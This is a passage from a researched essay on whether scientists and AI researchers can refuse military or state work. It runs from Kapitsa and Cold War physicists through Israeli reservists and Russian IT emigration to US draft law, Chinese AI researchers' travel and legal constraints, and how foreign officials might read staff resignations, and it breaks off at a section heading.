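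Kapitsa could not simply resign, because a 1940 decree had made it a crime for Soviet workers to leave their jobs without permission. He wrote to Stalin twice that autumn, asking for release. His complaints were about management. He wrote that Beria was a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He wanted a single, cheaper plan and a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa was really asking for more power over the project, and that his offer to resign was rhetoric.

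Stalin released Kapitsa from the atomic bomb project in December 1945. In August 1946, after a hostile review of his oxygen machines, the government removed him from the oxygen department and his institute. He did small experiments at his country house and tried to interest politicians in their military value. He became director again in 1955, after Stalin and Beria had died.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to The Independent's account of the physicist Yuli Khariton. Khariton had studied in Cambridge under Kapitsa's sponsorship and later headed the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. The project lost Kapitsa but kept other physicists he had helped to train.

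### Physicists in the cold war

Refusal was safer in West Germany in 1957. On 12 April, 18 leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, called on their country to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. They said that none of them would help produce, test or use them, according to the University of Göttingen's translation. A week earlier, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons by comparing them to artillery.

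Adenauer's government had no legal means of censoring or arresting the scientists, so it tried to discredit them. *Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011) describes how the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, accused them of doing communism a service. But even conservative newspapers admired the scientists, and an election was five months away, so Adenauer invited a delegation to his office.

Five of the scientists met Adenauer, who spoke for 45 minutes, and two generals explained the military balance. Adenauer's spokesman then produced a joint statement he had already drafted. The scientists got some changes, but the final text left out their argument that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons and presented their criticism as directed at every country. The government said only that it would not equip its army with nuclear weapons for the next 18 to 24 months.

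Adenauer's party also recruited an equally eminent physicist, Pascual Jordan. He wrote a pamphlet against his colleagues, and 100,000 copies were printed. The party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. Adenauer won the election with 50.2% of the vote.

West Germany never built a bomb, but the 18 scientists can take little of the credit. The country had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so there was no German project for them to leave. Strauss explored joint development with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended those talks when he took power in France in 1958. The scientists also campaigned for nuclear power, which used the same underlying technology, although one of them, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was necessarily a factory for nuclear explosives.

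Lorenz also points out that all but two of the 18 had worked on uranium research for the Nazi government during the war. After Germany's defeat, some of them suggested that they had deliberately held back from building a bomb, but most historians doubt this. Many of those who refused publicly in a peacetime democracy had therefore worked for a dictatorship in a total war, and nobody can now establish how reluctantly.

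American academics organised a much larger refusal in the 1980s. President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept SDI research money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October, the organisers claimed that nearly 60% of the faculty in 20 leading departments had signed, according to a newspaper report quoted alongside Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

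Most of the signers had never received the money they pledged to refuse. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had far less choice about who funded their research, and for some of them, signing would effectively have meant promising to resign. They instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit the programme to exploratory research.

Officials could find other scientists. By the time the pledge began, SDI's research office had received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists interested in its funding. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that only a small percentage of engineers had signed, and that very little of the programme was basic research. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon under-secretary, told senators he was not keen to fund people who were "outspoken" in rejecting the department's aims.

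The signers may also have been more united than their profession. In a telephone poll of 549 physicists, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues.

SDI continued until 1993, by which time the Cold War was over and the government had spent about $30 billion. Congress regularly gave the program less than Reagan asked for. The physicists' doubts probably helped members who wanted to cut it, as did the budget deficit and worries about arms treaties.

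### Israel's reservists

The Israeli reservists who protested in 2023 had more immediate power over their government than any of these scientists. Israel's air force relies on reserve pilots, who fly regularly to stay fit for operations and volunteer for much of this flying. They could stop volunteering without breaking the law, and the air force would notice within weeks.

They objected to a plan by Benjamin Netanyahu's government to weaken the courts. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in an elite fighter squadron said they would skip a day of training. Reservists in other units made similar threats. On 25 March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a halt to the legislation, warning that the dispute had reached the army and endangered security. Netanyahu announced the next day that he was dismissing Gallant. Huge demonstrations and a general strike followed. Netanyahu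 suspended the plan on 27 March, and Gallant kept his job.

The government revived part of the plan that summer. On 21 July more than 1,100 air force reservists, over 400 of them pilots, said they would stop volunteering if parliament limited judges' power to overturn unreasonable government decisions. Brothers in Arms, a reservists' protest group, then announced that 10,000 others would do the same. Parliament passed the law three days later by 64 votes to none, with the opposition absent. The Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven.

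The reservists therefore helped delay the law by about four months but could not stop it. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the strike and the crowds, though Gallant's warning suggests that the military threat mattered a lot.

The protest ended within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Brothers in Arms told its members to report for duty and redirected its organisation to help survivors and evacuated families. The army called up some 360,000 reservists, and many units had more volunteers than places. Nobody has published a count of how many of the July protesters came back, but commanders and organisers said almost all of them did.

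Dissent reappeared as the war went on. In April 2025 nearly 1,000 current and former air force reservists signed a letter asking the government to bring the remaining hostages home even if that meant ending the war. They did not refuse to serve, but the military said it would dismiss the signers who were still on active reserve duty.

### Russia's IT workers

In Russia, technology workers responded to the war more by leaving than by bargaining. More than 30,000 signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine in its first days. By late March 2022, the Russian Association for Electronic Communications, a trade body, estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT specialists had gone abroad. In December, the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000, or a tenth of the IT workforce, had left that year and not returned.

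Not all of them left as an act of refusal. Some feared conscription, others had foreign employers that moved them out of the country, and sanctions had made ordinary work harder. Shadayev said that 80% of those who left were still working for Russian companies from abroad.

The state first responded with incentives. Within a week of the invasion, President Putin signed a decree that freed IT companies from profit tax until the end of 2024, offered their staff cheap mortgages, and let young employees postpone military service. When Putin ordered a partial mobilisation in September, the defence ministry exempted graduates in IT jobs at approved companies. Some politicians wanted to ban Russians from working remotely from abroad, but Shadayev's ministry opposed a general ban, fearing it would drive them to foreign employers.

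The exemption lasted only as long as the job, so someone who resigned over military work risked being sent to the front. It gave people a reason to stay in Russia and avoid quarreling with their employer. Russia kept fighting and produced more weapons, and the departures probably hurt its economy more than its army.

| Case | Setting | Who refused or objected | State's response | Did the work stop? |
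|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Total war | One scientist left | False spying file, order of silence | No |
| Chicago petition, 1945 | Total war | 70 signed, but kept working | Groves delayed it, and officials listed the signers | No |
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Dictatorship at the start of the cold war | One scientist withdrew | Release, then loss of his main posts | No |
| West German physicists, 1957 | Cold war, democracy at peace | 18 | Public attacks, then talks and a rival expert | There was no bomb project to stop |
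| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Cold war, democracy at peace | About 6,500 | Officials relied on other researchers | No |
| Israeli reservists, 2023 | Before a major war | More than 11,000, by organisers' counts | A pause, then a narrower law | For about four months |
| Russian IT workers, 2022 | War on a neighbour | About 100,000 left, for mixed reasons | Tax breaks, mortgages, draft exemptions | No |

None of these refusals stopped a weapons programme. The only group that won a sizable concession had announced its demand in advance, could harm the state within weeks, and acted before the war began. The table leaves out scientists who quietly avoided military work or did it badly, because they rarely left a record.

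### Why people stop refusing

Most of the Israeli protesters returned to duty voluntarily after 7 October because they thought their families and neighbours were in danger and the dispute about judges could wait. Many Manhattan Project scientists had similar reasons for joining. Franck and Szilard were among those most inclined to worry about the bomb, but they had also fled Nazi Germany and so had the most reason to want it.

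War can also make a colleague's refusal, which may have seemed principled in peacetime, seem to put soldiers' lives at risk. In Granovetter's terms, this raises a person's threshold for joining in. Because war raises almost everyone's threshold at once, it can end a movement that looked strong a week earlier.

Even people who hate a weapon can decide to work on it if they believe the enemy will build it anyway. If Germany was going to have a bomb, an American physicist who refused to work on one would not have spared the world from nuclear weapons and might have left Hitler as the only person who had them. Scientists on both sides can reason this way, each group working because it expects the other to, and neither able to see whether the other would stop.

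The argument depends on intelligence that the government controls. In November 1944 an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, but most of the scientists at Los Alamos never saw them. Officials who want work to continue have little reason to announce that the enemy has given up. Work on the bomb continued even after Germany surrendered, with Japan as the target.

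Groves's division of tasks made refusal even harder. He let workers know only what their jobs required, so many of them did not know they were making a bomb and could not object to it. AI companies could divide classified work in the same way. An engineer might improve a model's ability to read satellite images without learning whether the model would be used to choose targets.

### What US law would allow in a war

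The United States can't conscript anyone unless Congress restores the president's power to draft people, which expired in 1973. Under current rules, men must register from age 18 to 25, which leaves out women and most senior researchers. Men on temporary work visas such as the H-1B don't have to register either.

A law that conscripted AI researchers would be unusual, but it would have precedents. In 1942 the US government registered men aged 45 to 64, whom it did not plan to send into battle, partly to find out what industrial skills they had. In 1950 Congress passed a special law that made doctors liable for service up to the age of 50. The agency that runs the draft keeps a standby plan for calling up medical workers, and in 2004 officials confirmed that they had discussed extending the idea to computer specialists.

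A drafted researcher could face a court martial for refusing an order. American law exempts conscientious objectors, but in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers only people who oppose all war. A researcher willing to defend the country but not to build an autonomous weapon would not qualify.

Congress has been more reluctant to conscript people for civilian work. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in 1944, and the House passed a version in 1945, but the Senate rejected the final bill. The government controlled labour indirectly. Workers in essential industries often needed a certificate before they could change employers, and a man of draft age who left such a job could lose his exemption from service. Russia's exemption for IT workers has the same effect.

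These controls would apply on top of the Defense Production Act, which binds companies. They could also remove a researcher's outside option. If every frontier company were doing war work and nobody could change jobs without permission, researchers would gain no leverage by threatening to join a competitor.

Emigrating would also be difficult. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Supreme Court let the government revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, and federal law lets the president set rules for when foreigners may leave. During a declared war, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 also allows the government to detain or deport citizens of the enemy country. Enrico Fermi, who led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, had needed permission to travel earlier that year because he was still an Italian citizen. In a war with China, the act could apply to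 many of the researchers American AI companies rely on.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. Dissent at AI companies continued. "We Will Not Be Divided" gained more than 200 signatures between 28 February and 10 March. The employees' court brief, the Google letter against classified work and the union vote at DeepMind all came after the first strikes.

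Resignations continued too. René Mayrhofer, the Android security director who left Google in June, called his decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October the Israeli news site ynet reported that a group of DeepMind employees had resigned over military sales and that others were leaving. Those who stayed feared that criticism would damage their careers, one of the reasons Rotblat's colleagues had given for staying at Los Alamos.

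American scientists have protested during a distant war before. On 4 March 1969, during the Vietnam War, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped work for a day to oppose the military use of science. After further protests, the university gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The laboratory became independent in 1973 and continued that work.

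The military had alternatives in 2026 as well, so objections at Google or OpenAI did not leave commanders without a model. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the US government said its forces had used Grok, xAI's model, in strikes on Iran.

Dissent can therefore survive a limited war, but employees faced very little pressure to give it up. The fighting was thousands of miles away and there was no draft. Iran had no frontier AI company, so nobody could argue that Iranian researchers would build the same systems if Americans refused. The main demands concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons and classified contracts, and a supporter of the war could agree with every demand.

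A war with China over Taiwan would test researchers much harder. China trains some of the world's best models, so it would be far more persuasive to argue that the enemy will build whatever they refuse to build. If American cities or large numbers of troops came under attack, many who signed letters in 2026 would probably return to work, as the Israeli pilots did, and those who still refused would have fewer places to go.

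## Can AI researchers in China refuse?

In a war with China, American researchers would be told that researchers in China will build whatever they refuse to build. How true that is depends partly on whether researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot could refuse too. Their skills are as scarce as those of their American counterparts, but they have less legal protection, organising independently is dangerous, and a growing number of them need permission to go abroad.

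Many AI researchers in China would not want to refuse. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and many engineers share his ambition for the country. Some have acted on it. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision.

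Private opinion is harder to measure. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, asked members of the public directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said yes. Other respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so their view of the party stayed hidden. Among them, estimated support was between 50% and 70%. If AI researchers resemble the public, most of them back the party and a large minority hide their doubts. A researcher with doubts therefore has little idea how many colleagues share them.

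### What the law asks of an employee

Foreign governments worry most about the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in The Diplomat's (2019) translation. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Unlike the American Defense Production Act, Article 7 places a duty on the engineer personally.

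Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Those who read it broadly point out that officials may question anyone, examine their files and commandeer their equipment, and that the law doesn't expressly allow anyone to refuse, as Lawfare noted. People who "obstruct" intelligence work can be detained or prosecuted, but the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help, according to WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that China's security laws might compel even Chinese employees of US firms to assist.

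The law can also be read more narrowly because of the words "according to law". Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect individuals' rights, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes agencies as holding the Article 14 power while they act within their proper authority. It also translates the key verb, *yaoqiu*, as "request", while The Diplomat uses "demand"; the Chinese word can mean either. In 2018, two Chinese lawyers acting for the telecoms company Huawei told American regulators that the law could not force a company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly mattered because no Chinese court would stop the security agencies from getting what they wanted.

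The law's wording still affects which demands an employee can most easily decline, though Clarke's point is hard to answer where the agencies care about the result. Suppose officers ask an engineer at Moonshot for users' conversations. That is intelligence work on any reading of the law, and an engineer who refuses risks up to 15 days' detention, or longer if prosecutors treat the refusal as a crime. If a manager instead asks the engineer to train a model to pick targets for the army, Article 7 may not apply, since the law describes intelligence work as gathering information to guide decisions. If it doesn't, the engineer can rely on ordinary employment law, which lets most employees resign with 30 days' notice. But after people leave posts with access to state secrets, the state can restrict their new jobs and travel for a period.

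Article 7 also requires citizens to keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work. An engineer who refused an officer's request could not lawfully tell colleagues about it, so even a successful refusal would probably not encourage others to refuse.

In wartime the duties would extend much further, because a 2010 law makes most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence service once the state declares a defence mobilisation. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a new law to make researchers of those ages liable for service.

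Staff also can't expect their employer to fight an order as Anthropic did. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted a share sale worth more than $30 billion by the payments company Ant Group, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A company facing that kind of penalty would side with the government no matter how many researchers threatened to leave.

### Organising without an independent union

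Every legal union in China belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. A new branch needs approval from the union above it. Staff at an Alibaba laboratory therefore have no equivalent of the Communication Workers Union to join, and no independent tribunal to order a ballot.

China's constitutions of 1975 and 1978 included a right to strike, but the 1982 constitution dropped it. Strikes aren't a crime in themselves. During a strike, the official union is supposed to pass on the workers' reasonable demands and help restart production. China Labour Bulletin, a monitoring group in Hong Kong that closed in 2025, recorded about 1,500 worker protests in 2024, mostly over unpaid wages. Local officials often tolerate such disputes and sometimes press the employer to pay.

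The Chinese authorities are much harsher towards people who organise. In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, asked the official union for approval and then tried to set up a branch. The company dismissed the leaders. That August police detained about 50 workers and supporters, including students from some of the country's best universities. In 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, a food delivery rider who ran online groups where thousands of riders shared advice and complaints, and held him for almost a year.

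The methods that help Western staff to refuse together are therefore risky in China. A public list of signatures would tell the police who had signed. Officials could treat whoever held the names for a conditional pledge as the leader of an illegal organisation. Chinese engineers already do work that others have refused. Google's staff protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine. Since 2023, every company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to make it follow the party's "core socialist values", and no organised staff protest against this rule has become public.

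Senior scientists have some room to speak. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese researchers joined foreign colleagues in calling for red lines on AI, including a ban on systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. But they addressed every country and did not accuse their own government of anything.

### 996.ICU

The largest known protest by Chinese technology workers was about their hours. On 26 March 2019 an anonymous programmer opened a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The name referred to working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and ending up in intensive care. That schedule can mean 72 hours at work a week, while Chinese law set a normal week of at most 44 hours and allowed up to 36 hours of overtime a month.

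Within weeks more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred the page. Contributors listed companies that demanded long hours and posted evidence. Two supporters, Katt Gu and Suji Yan, wrote a software licence that forbade companies to use a programmer's code if they broke labour law. Several Chinese web browsers, including Tencent's, blocked the page, but the government did not block GitHub, which Chinese technology companies need for their work. Employees of Microsoft, GitHub's owner, published a letter urging the company to keep the page online, and the page stayed up.

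Joining took little effort and carried little risk. Anyone could add a star under an invented name, everyone could see the total rise, and the page had no leader for the police to detain. This solved much of the problem that people are reluctant to act first, but only for adding a star, which withheld no labour from anyone.

The protest embarrassed employers. Jack Ma called the 996 schedule a blessing for young workers, then softened his remarks after a wave of criticism, and the party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, criticised compulsory overtime. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published sample cases confirming that such schedules were illegal, and ByteDance and another video company, Kuaishou, stopped requiring staff to work every other weekend. Long hours remain common, though, and the programmers may deserve only part of the credit for these changes,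 because the government was by then disciplining technology companies for many other reasons.

The page's organisers said they were not a political movement and wanted employers to respect existing labour law. The state could agree with them without giving anything up, and eventually did. A researcher who objects to a surveillance system has no such ally, because the state is the customer. Working hours also affected almost every programmer personally, and staff at Google and OpenAI were likewise most successful when their own money or rights were at stake.

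### Permission to travel

Researchers who can't protest might still leave, but leaving has become harder. In March 2025, Chinese authorities began warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder also cited insiders who said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand over their passports. It was unclear how many of DeepSeek's about 130 staff the rule covered, or whether the company or the state had imposed it.

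The case of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, showed that the Chinese government could still restrict people who had moved abroad. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that China routinely imposes such bans on people it may investigate.

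The planning agency then issued a one-sentence order to undo the sale, without giving reasons. The law firm O'Melveny concluded that a company can't escape Chinese scrutiny by moving its headquarters if its founders or core technology still have ties to the mainland. By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

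In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Academics and managers of state companies had faced similar rules for years, but Fortune noted that extending them to private AI companies was new. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described the controls as informal, with employers asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

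*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by late September officials had begun requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get permission even for short trips, and planned to add more people to the list. The rules are not a blanket ban, and it isn't clear whether they cover the relatives of everyone whose travel is restricted. Where they do, a researcher needs the goodwill of officials to take a family holiday, and might want to refuse those same officials' orders.

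One analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expected founders and top researchers to keep the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would move less. But the later travel limits restrict the most valuable people most, so a young engineer may now be freer to leave than a famous one. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that Bloomberg drew a similar conclusion, that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave.

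### Carrying knowledge across the border

State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September, also gave the commerce ministry and other central departments a written power to stop some Chinese citizens from leaving the country. They can use it against a citizen who breaks the rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. They normally have to explain their reasons in writing, but not where that could affect national security, according to the text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The order sets no time limit on this kind of ban.

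*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese export control body CISTEC, treats the order as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds, even when nobody has broken export rules. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read it as requiring an actual violation, and add that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The order's text supports Song and Guan's reading. But the travel approvals that Bloomberg described seem to depend on occupation and employer, so they probably rest on something other than this order. As of 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the new power.

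The power could grow if more AI knowledge counts as controlled technology. On 16 October China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents used in defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

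The technologies the draft covers may include what a researcher remembers, although the draft does not forbid anyone to take a job abroad. Under China's technology trade rules, passing on know-how through trade, investment or technical cooperation can count as an export, even if no file crosses the border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation could be a controlled transfer, and to review the position of any employee who plans to join a foreign competitor. A DeepSeek researcher who described a restricted training method to a new American employer might therefore break the export rules, and officials could then refuse to let that researcher leave China again after a visit home.

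Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption would protect much ordinary scientific discussion, since DeepSeek and its rivals publish a lot, but not the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model, which is what a foreign employer would pay most for.

China's new rules on outbound investment deal with people more directly. They cover work in other countries, cross-border technical guidance and cross-border training, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). But they apply to investors, and it is not clear that someone who simply resigns and emigrates counts as one.

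### Who stays abroad and who goes home

Most Chinese scientists who trained in the United States before these limits stayed there. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) reports that about 90% of Chinese graduates who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the country in February 2017. The proportion was similar among the leading AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025.

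The people building China's best models have mostly studied and worked only in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any experience at an American institution. Those who never left could probably get offers abroad on the strength of their work, but they have fewer former classmates and colleagues there to help them move.

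Some leading researchers have also returned to China. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its models. Anyone weighing the same move now has to consider that they might need permission to leave again.

US policy makes it harder for some researchers to leave China. A 2020 presidential order barred entry to many graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to Chinese universities that the US government associates with the military. Someone who studied at such a university and wants to avoid military work may be refused entry because of that degree.

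### Quiet refusal

A Chinese researcher with objections can still act on them without announcing them. One who is already abroad can stay there. This probably hurts the state more than any other quiet refusal, because the state loses all of that person's future work, often to a rival. But most people who stay abroad do so for pay, laboratories or their children's schooling, and the government can't tell from the total which of them were objecting.

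A researcher in China can choose to work for a company that makes shopping assistants instead of one that sells to the police. This works best at the start of a career. Any successful AI company may later attract the state's attention, as DeepSeek did, and specialists in training large models have few other employers. AI specialists often change jobs, so a move need not raise questions. But a non-compete clause can delay it for up to two years, and the new employer answers to the same government.

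A researcher who can't move can still work slowly. They might report that an approach looks unpromising, or give it less thought than it deserves, and a manager would struggle to prove that a failed experiment could have succeeded. In 2021 many young Chinese people declared online that they were "lying flat", meaning they would do the minimum at work. State media criticized them, and censors removed some of their groups. A researcher with an interesting problem and ambitious colleagues may find it hard to secretly hold back effort for years, and at a small company the others would soon notice.

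*Weapons of the Weak* (1985), by the anthropologist James C. Scott, makes the best-known case that hidden resistance matters. Scott lived in a Malaysian village and studied how poor farmers dragged their feet, pilfered and feigned ignorance. He argued that thousands of such acts can ruin a policy even though nobody makes a demand. In China, for example, farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed in 1978 to divide their collective's land among households, which was illegal. Harvests rose, provincial officials protected the farmers, and within a few years household farming became national policy.

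AI researchers lack two of the farmers' advantages. The farmers in Xiaogang produced more grain by disobeying, which gave officials a reason to tolerate them, but officials gain nothing when a researcher holds back a surveillance system. The state also could not replace hundreds of millions of farmers. If a few researchers avoid police contracts, willing colleagues take the work, and management may never learn that anyone objected.

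The state may not need their continued help either, because DeepSeek releases its model weights for anyone to download. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, Reuters reported later that year. A DeepSeek engineer who would have refused to work on the vehicle had probably already helped build the technology it needed.

The travel limits are the best evidence that the Chinese government worries about losing researchers, since officials would have little reason to collect passports from people they could easily replace. But so far they have responded by making it harder to leave, and there is no public sign that they have given up any military or surveillance project to keep researchers content. Quiet refusal may therefore slow Chinese AI slightly over many years but do very little to stop a particular order.

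Hidden discontent in China can occasionally become visible all at once. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against strict Covid controls. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the economic damage also contributed to that decision. Many of the protesters relied on the crowd for anonymity, but China's top AI researchers are too few to do the same.

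## Would a foreign government trust a pledge more because staff might refuse?

China restricts AI researchers' travel, so its officials evidently think that losing them matters. But those officials might doubt an American company's pledge even if its researchers threatened to leave. For the threat to reassure them, they would have to notice it, believe it, and expect it to outweigh whatever Washington could do to the company.

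### Why people believe costly promises

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people can gain by giving up some freedom. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would know it could keep their money. Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears he will go to the police. The victim can promise to keep quiet, but will have reason to talk once free. If he first confesses to a crime of his own, the kidnapper can expose him if he talks, which makes the promise believable.

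An AI company has a similar problem. It can sincerely promise foreigners that it will not build a surveillance tool, but they know it may want to break the promise once its home state applies pressure. They have more reason to believe the promise if giving in would hurt the company.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs by spending money now that it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. A president who makes a public threat, for example, may lose votes by retreating from it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

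Employees are a domestic audience of this kind. When a company publishes a red line and recruits people who care about it, the company ties its hands, because it will lose some of those people if it breaks the pledge. Researchers who resign and forfeit their shares sink a cost, but they bear most of it themselves. Their sacrifice proves that they were serious, but it is evidence about the company only if the colleagues who remain feel the same way.

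Judges can enforce a law against surveillance even if nobody at the company objects, and a foreign official can read the law. The most staff can do is hurt the company if it breaks its pledge, and the government can threaten to hurt it more. But the government can also repeal its own law or interpret it in secret, and neither would remove a researcher's objection. Staff might therefore reassure foreigners who don't trust American law.

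Historians have questioned how often governments pay attention to a rival's domestic audience. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that domestic audiences had decided the outcome of any of them. AI researchers can hurt their employer more directly than voters can hurt a president, but foreign officials know much less about researchers than about voters.

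### How much an observer should learn

Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company would hold firm if Washington pressed it to break a pledge. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence should raise that estimate only to the extent that the evidence is more likely at companies that would hold firm than at companies that would give in.

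Suppose 30 of 100 such companies would hold firm and 70 would give way. Staff would write a protest letter at 90% of the firm companies, which is 27, and at 60% of the others, which is 42. If the official sees a letter, the company is one of those 69, and the chance that it is firm rises only from 30% to 39% (27 in 69). Staff give up little by writing a letter, so they write one at most companies of either kind.

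Now suppose leading researchers give up valuable shares and resign while the company is still negotiating. Assume this happens at 30% of firm companies, where many more people are prepared to follow them, and at 3% of the others. The official would then expect such resignations at nine firm companies and about two others, so the chance that this company is firm rises to 81%.

| What the official sees (invented figures) | Share of firm companies | Share of other companies | Chance that this company is firm |
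|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| A protest letter | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| No letter, when one was expected | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Costly resignations during negotiations | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| Resignations after the company has given way | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Resignations, but no way to tell which kind | 32% | 23% | 37% |

People may also resign because the company has already given in. If the official knows this is why they left, the estimate should fall to 4%. If the official can't tell why they left, the estimate should rise only to 37%, which is lower than it would be after just a letter.

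Most of the known resignations in 2026 followed a deal. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI eight days after its agreement with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind about six weeks after Google's agreement. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported two more researchers' departures in October. Garden leave and confidentiality clauses can make the timing and motive of a resignation even harder for a foreign government to work out.

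An official would also struggle to choose realistic percentages because there have been few cases. The best-known letters of 2026 came from staff at Google and OpenAI, both of which accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's staff had little reason to petition leaders who were already refusing. If staff wrote letters at 40% of firm companies and 60% of the others, a letter would lower the official's estimate of the chance that a company is firm from 30% to 22%.

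Turner argues that other parties also learn from inaction. Several senior people at Google had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and most of them stayed after the company signed its contract. Turner thinks this gives others reason to discount whatever such people promise next.

### What the Pentagon made of Google's staff

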